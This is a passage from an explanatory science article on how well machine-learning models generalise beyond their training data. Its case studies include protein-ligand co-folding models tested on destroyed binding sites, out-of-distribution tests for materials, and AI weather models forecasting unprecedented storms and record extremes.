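Chen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They ran it on the original motion but replaced the internal values of selected parts with those from a run on the altered motion. Replacing nine of the 18 parts recovered 91% of the score, while replacing the other nine left the prediction almost unchanged. Most of the effect came from attention, the mechanism that determines which moments in the recording the network compares. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention calculates speed by comparing positions at different times,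 using short gaps for fast motion and long gaps for slow motion. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing these parts changed the prediction in the way the law requires.

The range of the test was narrow, however. The highest radial speed in training was 2.24 metres per second, and the radar can't resolve speeds above 2.6. A factor of 1.16 takes the fastest motion only 16% beyond the training range, and smaller factors mostly produce speeds already in the training data. Outside the tested range, the model's predictions no longer matched the law closely. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the limit of the radar, that of the training data or both. They also note that they studied one linear law known in advance, changed the speed of the whole body uniformly, and reduced each spectrum to its average frequency.

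### What each test establishes

| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for new orbits from the same generator | Accuracy within the support | Whether the model uses a force |
| Fine-tuning on new labels | The model extends new tasks as the law would | Whether it would do so with other tasks or more unusual orbits |
| Linear probe | The network contains the quantity | Whether its predictions depend on it |
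| Symbolic regression | A short formula matches the network where someone sampled it | Whether the formula holds elsewhere |
| Changing inputs and internal parts | The response follows the law, and certain parts carry it | What happens beyond the changes tried |

A direct test would be to train a model only on ellipses and then have it predict the path of a body that escapes. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, a planet that starts 0.4 units from the Sun can have a speed of up to 2.12. At that speed, it travels out to 3.6 units and turns back. With 6% more speed, it would never return. A model that always fits an ellipse would still predict a return, but a model that computes the force could predict the escape. Until the planet passed 3.6 units, the second model would need the force only at distances covered in training. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would do better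 on such unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

*Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) describes a related experiment using a learner with more built-in structure. The learner assumes that a single function of two neighbouring positions governs the motion, through a general equation of mechanics, and fits that function to data. It was trained on the orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Ceres and Jupiter. It then predicted the paths of objects launched from the points where Earth and Mercury come closest to the Sun, at higher speeds than the planets have there. The predictions were largely correct without the learner being given Newton's law of gravitation, but they were less accurate in a region that none of the training orbits crossed.

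## Drug molecules and proteins: predicting that nothing binds

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, no planet escaped its star, because the researchers had chosen starting conditions that kept every planet in orbit. Experimental data can lack an outcome just as completely even when nobody chose to exclude it. Many drugs work by fitting into a hollow in a protein, called a binding site or pocket, and changing what the protein does. Most small molecules don't fit a given pocket, so anyone searching for a drug needs to know when a molecule won't bind. The public archive of protein structures contains almost no examples of molecules failing to bind.

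### An archive of molecules that bind

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. A small molecule that binds to it is called a ligand. Co-folding models predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. Others include RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

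The user gives AlphaFold 3 the protein's sequence of residues and the ligand's chemical structure. A search program adds the sequences of related proteins, aligned residue by residue, and sometimes their known structures as templates. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, like the video models, but it removes noise from atom positions instead of frames. It also gives each structure a confidence score, so users can generate several and keep the one that scores highest.

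These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures determined by experiment. Researchers typically grow a crystal of the protein with the ligand in it and work out the atoms' positions from how the crystal scatters X-rays. A molecule that doesn't bind doesn't appear in the structure, and an entry for the bare protein doesn't list the molecules that failed to bind. Nearly all the pairs of protein and ligand in the archive are therefore pairs that bind. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that pharmaceutical companies hold much of the data on molecules that don't bind.

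A co-folding model outputs a position for every atom of the ligand, so it has no explicit output for "does not bind", whereas a classifier can include a class that has no training examples. The co-folding model could still place the ligand away from the pocket or report low confidence, but it has hardly any training pairs from which to learn when to do so.

### Destroying a binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, created the missing cases. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups, which positively charged residues in the enzyme's pocket hold in place. Masters and colleagues selected the eleven residues whose side chains (the parts that differ from one amino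 acid to another) come within 3.5 ångströms (Å), or 0.35 nanometres, of the ATP. For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

They changed all eleven residues in three ways. In the first, each became glycine, which has practically no side chain, so the pocket lost its grip on the ligand. In the second, each became phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily ring fills the space where ATP would sit. The third change replaced each residue with a very dissimilar one. Masters and colleagues measured dissimilarity by a distance $d$, whose square is

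$$d^2=\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{\sigma_p^2}+\frac{(v_1-v_2)^2}{\sigma_v^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $v_1$ are the polarity and volume of the old amino acid, $p_2$ and $v_2$ are those of the new one, and the two $\sigma$ put both properties on a common scale. Six residues became tryptophan, the largest amino acid. Three became aspartate, which is negatively charged like the phosphate tail, and the two positively charged lysines became glycine.

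To find out what physics predicts, Masters and colleagues simulated the motion of the atoms under standard force formulas. They added artificial pushes that made the ligand enter and leave the pocket often, then corrected for the pushes to get the probability that it is bound. They counted it as bound if its atoms were on average less than 2 Å from their positions in the crystal. (The average is a root mean square, or RMSD.)

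| Residues in the CDK2 site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Where the models placed ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | All four in the site, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold) |
| All glycine | 0.42 | All four in the site, in roughly the same pose |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 entirely in the site; the other two shifted it but still favoured the site |
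| Dissimilar | 0.00 | All four in the site, with little change of pose |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the simulation, the change only about halved the odds of binding, because ATP keeps its contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so a model that leaves ATP in the emptied pocket may well be right. The predictions for the other two changes are much harder to defend. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible because atoms repel each other at short range. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 did respond to the altered residues to some extent, stacking ATP's flat ring against one of the new tryptophans. The contact was realistic, but it was in a place that ATP could no longer occupy.

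The user asked the models where ATP binds, not whether it does. The old pocket could be the best guess if ATP binds at all, but that doesn't explain the overlapping atoms. Users would also have to rely on the confidence rating to judge whether ATP binds, and the rating was a poor guide. Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. After each change, more than half of the poses that the model had predicted correctly stayed the same. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, between 42% and 52% still matched the original pose, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins.

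The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorized it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the changes on another enzyme, MEK1, bound to an inhibitor. None of the four models had trained on this complex. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 placed the inhibitor almost correctly in the natural protein and kept it there through all three changes, while RoseTTAFold misplaced it even in the natural protein. The complex was not very unusual, though, scoring 46 out of 100 on the similarity scale that Škrinjar and colleagues devised.

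#### Changing the ligand instead

Masters and colleagues also kept a protein intact and altered the ligand. Glucose binds to one enzyme mostly through hydrogen bonds, and each added methyl group removes one of these bonds and takes up space. In the simulation, the probability of binding was 0.91 for ordinary glucose, 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and zero with three or more. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved the sugar out too gradually, and Boltz-1 left it close to the site even with every position methylated. Chai-1 moved it out at the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but Chai-1 was too sensitive, because in their simulation the sugar should still have been bound at that point.

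They also replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying up to three positive charges, which the pocket should repel. RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly moved the molecule. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the charged end partly out of the pocket and left the other end in place. The simulated probability of the original pose was zero, but that probability is for the whole molecule, including the charged groups, so the molecule could still stay attached at one end.

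#### Why the altered site made so little difference

Masters and colleagues suspect that the network's inputs are the cause. Eleven changes hardly affect CDK2's overall resemblance to its relatives, so a search for them probably returns the same proteins as before. Much of the network's input would then be the same even though the pocket has changed. In the training data, belonging to this family and having a pocket that holds ATP went together, as blue and square did in one of the video experiments, so a model could fit the data by learning either. The alignments are a more likely cause than the templates, because Škrinjar and colleagues found no significant difference in AlphaFold 3's accuracy on natural complexes when they switched the templates off.

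### How accuracy falls with distance

Škrinjar and colleagues asked how well the same kind of model performs on natural complexes unlike its training data. Their paper first circulated in 2025 under the title *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* Their dataset, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 high-quality complexes that entered the PDB after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix.

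For each test complex, they searched the older part of the archive for the most similar one. For a training complex $k$, the similarity is

$$\text{similarity}_k=100\times c_k\times\text{SuCOS}_k$$

where $c_k$ is the share of residues around the test ligand that line up with residues around the training ligand. SuCOS compares the two ligands after the program has laid one over the other. It is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how well their chemical features coincide (charges, rings and groups that form hydrogen bonds) and one for how much their volumes overlap. A high score therefore needs a similar ligand, in a similar pose, in a corresponding pocket.

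A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's RMSD was below 2 Å and a second score, for the distances between ligand and protein atoms, was above 0.8. For all four models, the success rate rose with similarity to the training data. *Co-Folding Models*, an article in the trade magazine IPT Online, describes the decline as nearly linear, down to about 20% for the most novel poses. The 20% figure is rough because the most novel group is small. Polaris' page for *Runs N' Poses*, a hosted version of the benchmark, lists 76 cases in that group and 477 in the most familiar one. With 76 cases, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

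To check whether novel complexes are harder for any method, Škrinjar and colleagues used a conventional docking program, which tries positions for a ligand in a fixed pocket and scores them with approximate physical formulas. When given the pocket's true shape, the program did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data, so the physics of novel complexes is not harder. But nobody knows that shape before the experiment. When given AlphaFold 3's predicted pocket instead, the program also became less accurate as the complexes became more novel, because the predicted pockets were slightly the wrong shape or in the wrong place.

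Even at similarities between 30 and 40, the models usually found roughly the right pocket but got the new ligand's pose within it wrong. Unfamiliar proteins were rarely the problem, since test proteins in this range still shared on average more than 60% of their sequence with the nearest training case. At low similarity, the models did somewhat better on ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, perhaps because those ligands appeared in many different pockets during training. Variety seems to have helped here, as it did for combinations of objects in the video models.

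Copying could plausibly explain why models score well on familiar complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues tested a simple baseline that took the most similar training complex, transferred its ligand's pose to the new ligand as far as the two molecules shared a structure, and then removed clashes. Judged by RMSD alone, it came close to AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes. The baseline had an unfair advantage, because choosing the most similar complex required knowing the correct answer. Its result still shows that a method can score well on familiar complexes without using a law of binding.

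The result also changes how to interpret earlier scores. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 predicted the pose to within 2 Å in 80.5% of cases on PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark, and in 93.2% when it was also given the pocket's location. Škrinjar and colleagues calculate that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters have a similarity to the training set above 50.

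### Newer models and replies from developers

More data of the same kind have not obviously helped. Boltz-2's training data ran to June 2023 and included more than 25,000 additional PDB entries. More test complexes then had a close match in the training data, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 was not discernibly better than Boltz-1. Built-in physics has helped with the narrower problem of physically impossible poses. Boltz-1x removes most of them by steering the denoising with formulas that penalise clashes and wrong geometry. These formulas don't determine which of the remaining poses is right, and the success rate still depends on similarity to the training data in the same way.

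Goddard and Croll (2026) report that AlphaFold 3, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2 also make chemical errors, giving more than half of ligands a shape that contradicts the chemical structure in the input. In one example, AlphaFold 3 flattened a puckered ring of six carbon atoms into benzene, which is a different molecule.

Protenix's developers list memorisation among their model's expected limitations, and several other groups now test their models on Runs N' Poses. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has made the most ambitious claim. In February 2026 it announced a system called IsoDDE, which it said more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the most novel group in the benchmark. Dubach gives the figures as 50% and roughly 23% in a blog post. If the group has about 76 cases, the difference is too large to be luck, and it suggests that the decline in accuracy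 with novelty isn't a fixed limit of learned models. But IsoDDE would still get half of the hardest cases wrong. Scientific American reported that the company is keeping the model private, so outside scientists can only guess how it works and can't test it on altered binding sites.

Older models also do better in practice than the word "memorisation" suggests. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on structures of one coronavirus protein, determined after the models' training cutoffs. Each model placed more than half of the 557 ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, but the models missed common changes in the protein's shape. Because these structures all share one protein, they test new ligands but not new pockets. The study also included three virtual screens, in which a program must pick the likely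 binders out of many candidates, a task closer to predicting that nothing binds. A review of the revised study concludes that conventional docking was better at screening, while co-folding was better at predicting the poses of ligands already known to bind.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined how likely Boltz-2 is to generate each possible structure, including very rare ones. His method repeatedly alters the random noise behind a generated structure and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that lets him recover the original probabilities. One test used a protein with two pockets. When only one ligand was present, Boltz-2 placed it in the first pocket in 99.97% of structures. When Hasyim added a second ligand that also binds in the first pocket, Boltz-2 placed the first ligand in the other pocket in 99.99% of structures. This response is physically correct, but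 Boltz-2 had trained on structures that show these arrangements.

Better evidence that Boltz-2 learned some physics comes from EF-Tu, a protein with known open and closed forms. Boltz-2 very occasionally generated a half-open form that matches nothing in its training set. One force field gave that form an energy minimum, but another did not.

The same work found a second outcome that the archive underrepresents, the unfolded state. Chignolin, a tiny protein of ten residues, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but only 0.0025% of Boltz-2's structures departed from the folded shape. The PDB contains mostly well-ordered molecules because those are the ones whose atoms researchers can locate. Hasyim found that Boltz-2 got the proportions between states wrong in nearly every case he tried, usually by favouring forms close to the crystal structures.

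### New materials that are not new to the model

Runs N' Poses showed that a test case isn't novel just because it is newer than the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving a whole category of cases out of training may not make them novel either. The researchers used three materials databases and mainly predicted formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a material forms from its elements. In more than 700 tasks, they withheld every material with a certain property, such as containing magnesium or having a certain crystal symmetry, and tested models on those materials.

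Most of these tasks were easy. In one database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN reached an $R^2$ above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. Both models describe an element by attributes such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so a withheld metal resembles elements in the training data. A language model that treated each element's symbol as a separate word lacked these attributes and did worst on most of the elements it was tested on. The errors were largest for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Li and colleagues couldn't find a single attribute that explains this, since chlorine also attracts electrons strongly but withholding it didn't produce large errors.

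They distinguish two meanings of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data. It is representationally OOD if its materials lie outside the region covered by the training data in the model's representation. To measure the second, they reduced the representation to two dimensions and estimated how densely training materials surround each test material. In the magnesium task, 76% of the test materials fell in well-covered areas. In the oxygen task, 87% fell outside such areas, and the $R^2$ for those materials was close to zero.

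The distinction settles one dispute about scale. Other researchers had reported that models trained on simpler materials succeeded on materials with five or more elements, and had presented this as an ability that emerges in large models. On the map, 92% of those materials lay inside the training region, and the error fell steadily as the data grew. But ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold when its training set, which contained no hydrogen, grew from about ten thousand to a million materials, because the extra examples fitted the model more closely to a chemistry that hydrogen doesn't share.

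The map is an imperfect guide. Li and colleagues report that density and error are only loosely related for individual materials, and they chose the threshold that separates inside from outside. A more basic problem arises when the description comes from the model being tested. If that description leaves out a feature that matters, a new case will be placed among familiar ones.

### Measuring how new a case is

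The altered CDK2 pocket is probably such a case. If the network's description depends mostly on alignments that haven't changed, a density map based on it would put the altered protein close to the original. The scale from Runs N' Poses would also miss the change, because its pocket term checks only whether residues line up, not which residues they are. A prediction that leaves ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine would match the old crystal structure almost perfectly on that scale. A ligand that doesn't bind also has no correct pose to compare with the training set.

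For binding, a measure of novelty should therefore include the contacts between the ligand and particular side chains. Škrinjar and colleagues counted the types of contact that a test complex shares with its nearest training complex, and found the same decline in accuracy. The choice of measure made little difference on natural complexes, since similar pockets usually hold similar ligands in similar ways, but it would matter a great deal on altered pockets.

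Common shortcuts for identifying new test cases work less well. Developers often treat a protein as new if it shares less than 40% of its sequence with any training protein, but Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs below that threshold with the same fold, pocket and binding pose. Splitting by date is no safer, as three quarters of the ligands in their later complexes had a similarity to the training data above 50. A more informative evaluation reports the accuracy and number of cases at each level of similarity, alongside the score of a method that only copies the nearest training example.

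A user judging a single prediction doesn't know the true pose. Hasyim's version of SuCOS avoids this problem by comparing each generated pose, instead of the crystal pose, with the training ligands. A high value means that the model may be repeating a pose from its training data, though the pose could still be correct.

Blind tests remove the risk that the answers were in the training data. The blog BLOPIG announced that the OpenBind project will run one in the autumn of 2026. Participants will predict how 400 compounds sit in an enzyme of the Zika virus. Several structures of that enzyme are already public, so the organisers will need to measure how much each compound differs from known cases. All 400 compounds bind, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can recognise a compound that doesn't bind.

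## Storms and climates outside the weather record

Whereas the Protein Data Bank lacks non-binding molecules because of how researchers determine structures, the weather record lacks some storms because it is short. Detailed global data cover only a few decades, while the worst storm that could strike a given coast may come once in several centuries. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for a weather event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Such events can do the most damage, and global warming makes some of them more likely.

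### Two ways to make a forecast

A numerical weather model starts from physical laws. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells and uses the equations for moving air, heat and water vapour to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity will change in each cell over a short time step. It then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the forecast date. The same equations apply to a light breeze and a hurricane, but the model uses approximate formulas, partly tuned to observations, for clouds and turbulence smaller than a grid cell.

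An AI weather model learns from pairs of successive states. The attributes are the state of the atmosphere at one time, and the label is its state a few hours later. With $x(t)$ for the state at time $t$, $M$ for the network and $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters, training looks for

$$x(t+6\text{ hours})\approx M\big(x(t),\theta\big)$$

FourCastNet, an early model of this kind from the chip maker Nvidia and its partners, describes the state of the atmosphere with 20 variables at each point of a quarter-degree global grid. It forecasts five days ahead in 20 steps, using the output of each step as the input to the next.

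The training states usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by fitting a numerical model to observations. The states therefore largely obey that model's equations, which the network never receives. Once trained, AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than numerical models, and the best match or beat them on the usual measures of accuracy.

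### Training without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by removing strong tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific) from FourCastNet's training data, which covered 1979 to 2015. They then tested the model on the strongest storms of 2018 to 2023.

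Forecasters sort these storms into five categories by wind speed. Sun and colleagues used sea-level air pressure instead, because a stronger storm has lower pressure at its centre. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or higher. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Intense storms are weaker in ERA5 than they were in reality, so these categories apply only within ERA5, not to measured winds.

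| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts for unseen Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25%, none of them with a strong storm | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong storms | The 25% with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Those with such a pressure in that basin | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
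| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Those with such a pressure in that basin | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

For each training set, the researchers trained five networks from different random starting values. They used each network to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 51 slightly different starting states, which makes 5,100 forecasts per training set. As a control, they also removed a quarter of the data at random. This did no harm, so the missing storms must explain the failure.

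In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full and random sets predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening from the start and then slowly strengthening again, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

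The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms intensified it reasonably well for about a day, until the real pressure came near the threshold, and then almost stopped. When a forecast began a day after the crossing, they weakened the storm, returning it towards pressures found in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

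The usual scores showed none of this. The networks trained without strong storms were as accurate as the full networks on global weather, tropical weather and storms of Categories 1 and 2, and they predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. Large-scale winds steer a storm, and those winds were not unusual. Unusual paths are harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu-Weather model beat numerical models on storm tracks overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

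#### Why strong storms elsewhere helped

The reduced training set still contained pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun and colleagues had left in mid-latitude storms, where such pressures are common. Judged by pressure alone, Hurricane Lee was within the training range.

The middle-latitude storms didn't help because they work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from water vapour that condenses as moist air rises, and its winds are strongest close to the centre. A middle-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In the tropics, winds increase steadily as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes the relationship is much weaker, and winds are often light even where the pressure is very low. The networks' training data lacked examples of very low pressure combined with the winds, warmth and moisture of a tropical storm.

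Strong tropical storms in other oceans do have that combination. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms did as well as the full networks on three of the 13 Category 5 storms there, and overall they did better than the networks trained without any strong storms. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because a network can infer a storm's location from its inputs and so could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The Atlantic test was easier. Atlantic storms made up only about 9% of the removed snapshots, against 51% for the western Pacific, so the networks in the Atlantic test still had most of the strong storms in their training data.

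#### Good forecasts without a balance of forces

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks had learned a physical relation that holds in these storms. A few kilometres up, air circling a storm is pushed inwards by the pressure difference and outwards by its own rotation and that of the Earth. The two nearly cancel:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the speed of the circling wind, $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ depends on the latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20 degrees north, the surface of equal pressure must rise by about 5 metres for each kilometre outward.

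The storms in ERA5 obey this relation. The forecast storms broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the full networks' storms were no more consistent with it than those of the networks trained without strong storms. The full networks could therefore forecast a Category 5 storm fairly well without getting one of its main balances right, which makes it doubtful that imposing the balance on the other networks would have fixed their forecasts.

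The experiment used only one model, and a fairly old one, because it required training 25 networks, each of which took about a week on four processors. Sun and colleagues expect other models to fail in the same way because those models learn from the same kind of pairs, but the experiment didn't test this. The networks also had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5 with no examples in between, so the results don't show how a network trained on Category 4 storms would handle a storm slightly stronger than any on record.

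### Dubai's rain in April 2024

The idea for the withholding experiment came from an analysis of how models performed on a real storm, with no data deliberately withheld from their training. The storm flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that 144 millimetres fell at Dubai Airport, as much as normally falls there in a year and a half.

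*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three AI models forecast the storm: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, AIFS from ECMWF, and FuXi from Chinese researchers. Peak rainfall in ERA5, averaged over a 100-kilometre-wide box around the city, was 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres for the same box in the training data.

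GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks above 50 millimetres five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 millimetres eight days ahead. FuXi predicted the right time and place but only about 25 millimetres. ECMWF's numerical model also forecast the storm accurately.

Sun and colleagues distinguish extrapolation from translocation, in which a model carries over what it has learned from equally strong or stronger events of the same type in other places. The successful Dubai forecast seems to fit translocation, even though the predicted rainfall was far above anything in the local record. Dubai's storm was a middle-latitude storm that had come unusually far south, and the training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours. Even at Dubai, neither the strength of the south wind nor the humidity was unprecedented,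 but their combination was new and brought in more moisture than the area had received in the training years.

#### Capping the rain elsewhere

Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the other storms would have taken too much computation. Sun and colleagues instead trained the finished model a little further on altered data from 2008 to 2017. They changed the data only by capping rainfall at 30 millimetres in 12 hours for storms of the same type outside the Dubai area, and left Dubai's own records as they were. If GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms at Dubai, the cap shouldn't matter.

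Altering the training data greatly affected the model's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm, which was slightly more than 30 millimetres. The model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates hardly changed. Its rainfall forecasts for the tropics, where the data were unaltered, also stayed about the same.

This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on what it learned elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation than the experiment with tropical cyclones, which withheld strong storms instead of capping their rainfall. Withholding strong storms leaves a model with no information about how much rain they bring, whereas capping taught GraphCast, falsely, that a storm with plenty of moisture never brings more than 30 millimetres. Even a model that had learned a correct general relation between moisture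 and rain, and could extend it, would have unlearned it from such data.

How the information travels is less clear. Sun and colleagues calculated how strongly the predicted rain at Dubai responds to small changes in the input at every other place. Even for a six-hour forecast, they found some influence from as far away as the eastern Pacific, farther than wind could carry anything in that time. But they note that this response doesn't prove that the model learned from distant storms. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that GraphCast applies the same trained parameters everywhere on the globe, so training on a storm over Florida adjusts the parameters that later produce the forecast for Dubai.

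#### Rare storms and blurred forecasts

A test of extrapolation that rules out transfer from other storms would need a storm beyond the global record, and the test years had none. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked between 30 and 60 millimetres. The training data included amounts up to 126 millimetres, so GraphCast failed on amounts that were rare but within the range of its training data.

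Part of the trouble is that training on squared error blurs forecasts, because it rewards predicting the average outcome. Suppose that 60 millimetres of rain will fall on one of three towns, each equally likely. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 20 millimetres for all three, even though that outcome cannot happen. At longer lead times, the location of the rain is less certain, so the forecast that minimises expected squared error is flatter. Neural networks also learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, which adds to the blurring.

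FuXi's forecasts fit this explanation. It predicted 44 millimetres of rain for Dubai one day ahead, well above the local maximum in its training data, but 25 millimetres for the same storm five days ahead. Blurring, unlike rarity, can explain why the earlier forecast was lower.

### Errors that grow with the size of the record

Single storms can't show how often AI models fail outside the record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind speed at a grid point broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's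 high-resolution numerical forecast.

Over all weather in 2020, the AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all forecast lengths, and all except Pangu-Weather predicted temperature better at most of them. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lengths. Its lead was largest for short forecasts and shrank beyond five days.

The AI models made hot records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak, and they forecast too few records. In forecasts two days ahead, their average error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, and most of that error was bias. For cold records, the error of HRES stayed nearly constant whatever the margin. HRES underestimated the larger heat and wind records, but by much less than the AI models did. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls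 short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

#### Does a growing error mean a ceiling?

A forecast that could never go beyond the old record would miss by at least one degree more for each degree by which the weather exceeded it. But errors also grow steadily for models that have no ceiling at all. Suppose that temperatures at some place follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Model A always forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, and its information leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. Model B has better information, which leaves only 10% unexplained, but it forecasts one possible outcome instead of the average, as a single run of a numerical model does. If $u$ is the unexplained share and the observed temperature is $y$ above normal, both models fall short on average by

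$$u\,y$$

so their bias grows in proportion to $y$.

| | Model A (average) | Model B (single outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all days | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Average shortfall when the observed value is 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error on those days | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Mean squared error when the forecast value is 4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Model A has a lower error than Model B across all days but a higher error on extreme days. The AI models showed the same pattern, but neither Model A nor Model B has any difficulty with extremes. Model B's overall error is higher because it includes the uncertainty twice, once from the weather and once from the model's selection of an outcome.

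The last row shows how to distinguish this explanation from a real ceiling. If we select days by the forecast instead of the observation, Model A wins clearly. Zhang and colleagues also ran this comparison, because selecting by observation can favour models that predict too many extremes. HRES still did better. Averaging is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason, and these AI models probably have trouble with values beyond the record.

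That is harder to reconcile with the Dubai study than it first seems. A record for June in Siberia would be an ordinary temperature in Arabia, so most of these records lie within the global range of the training data. Training on heat elsewhere evidently didn't help the models enough. Perhaps a Siberian heatwave has too little in common with an Arabian summer, just as middle-latitude storms had too little in common with hurricanes.

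#### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models generate many possible outcomes instead of predicting the average. Each outcome is as sharp as real weather, so forecasters can use the full set to estimate the probability of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of numerical forecasts from slightly different starting points. The AI models were better at forecasting heat extremes over land, including records, in all regions and for all forecast lengths considered. They also missed fewer records, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. Wessel and colleagues argue that many of the reported weaknesses of AI models came from comparing single forecasts designed to predict different quantities.

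For heat, then, whatever limited GraphCast and FuXi doesn't limit all models that learn from pairs of states. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of fairer scoring from that of better models, because the scoring and the models both changed. It also covers only heat, not the cold and wind records on which the older models failed.

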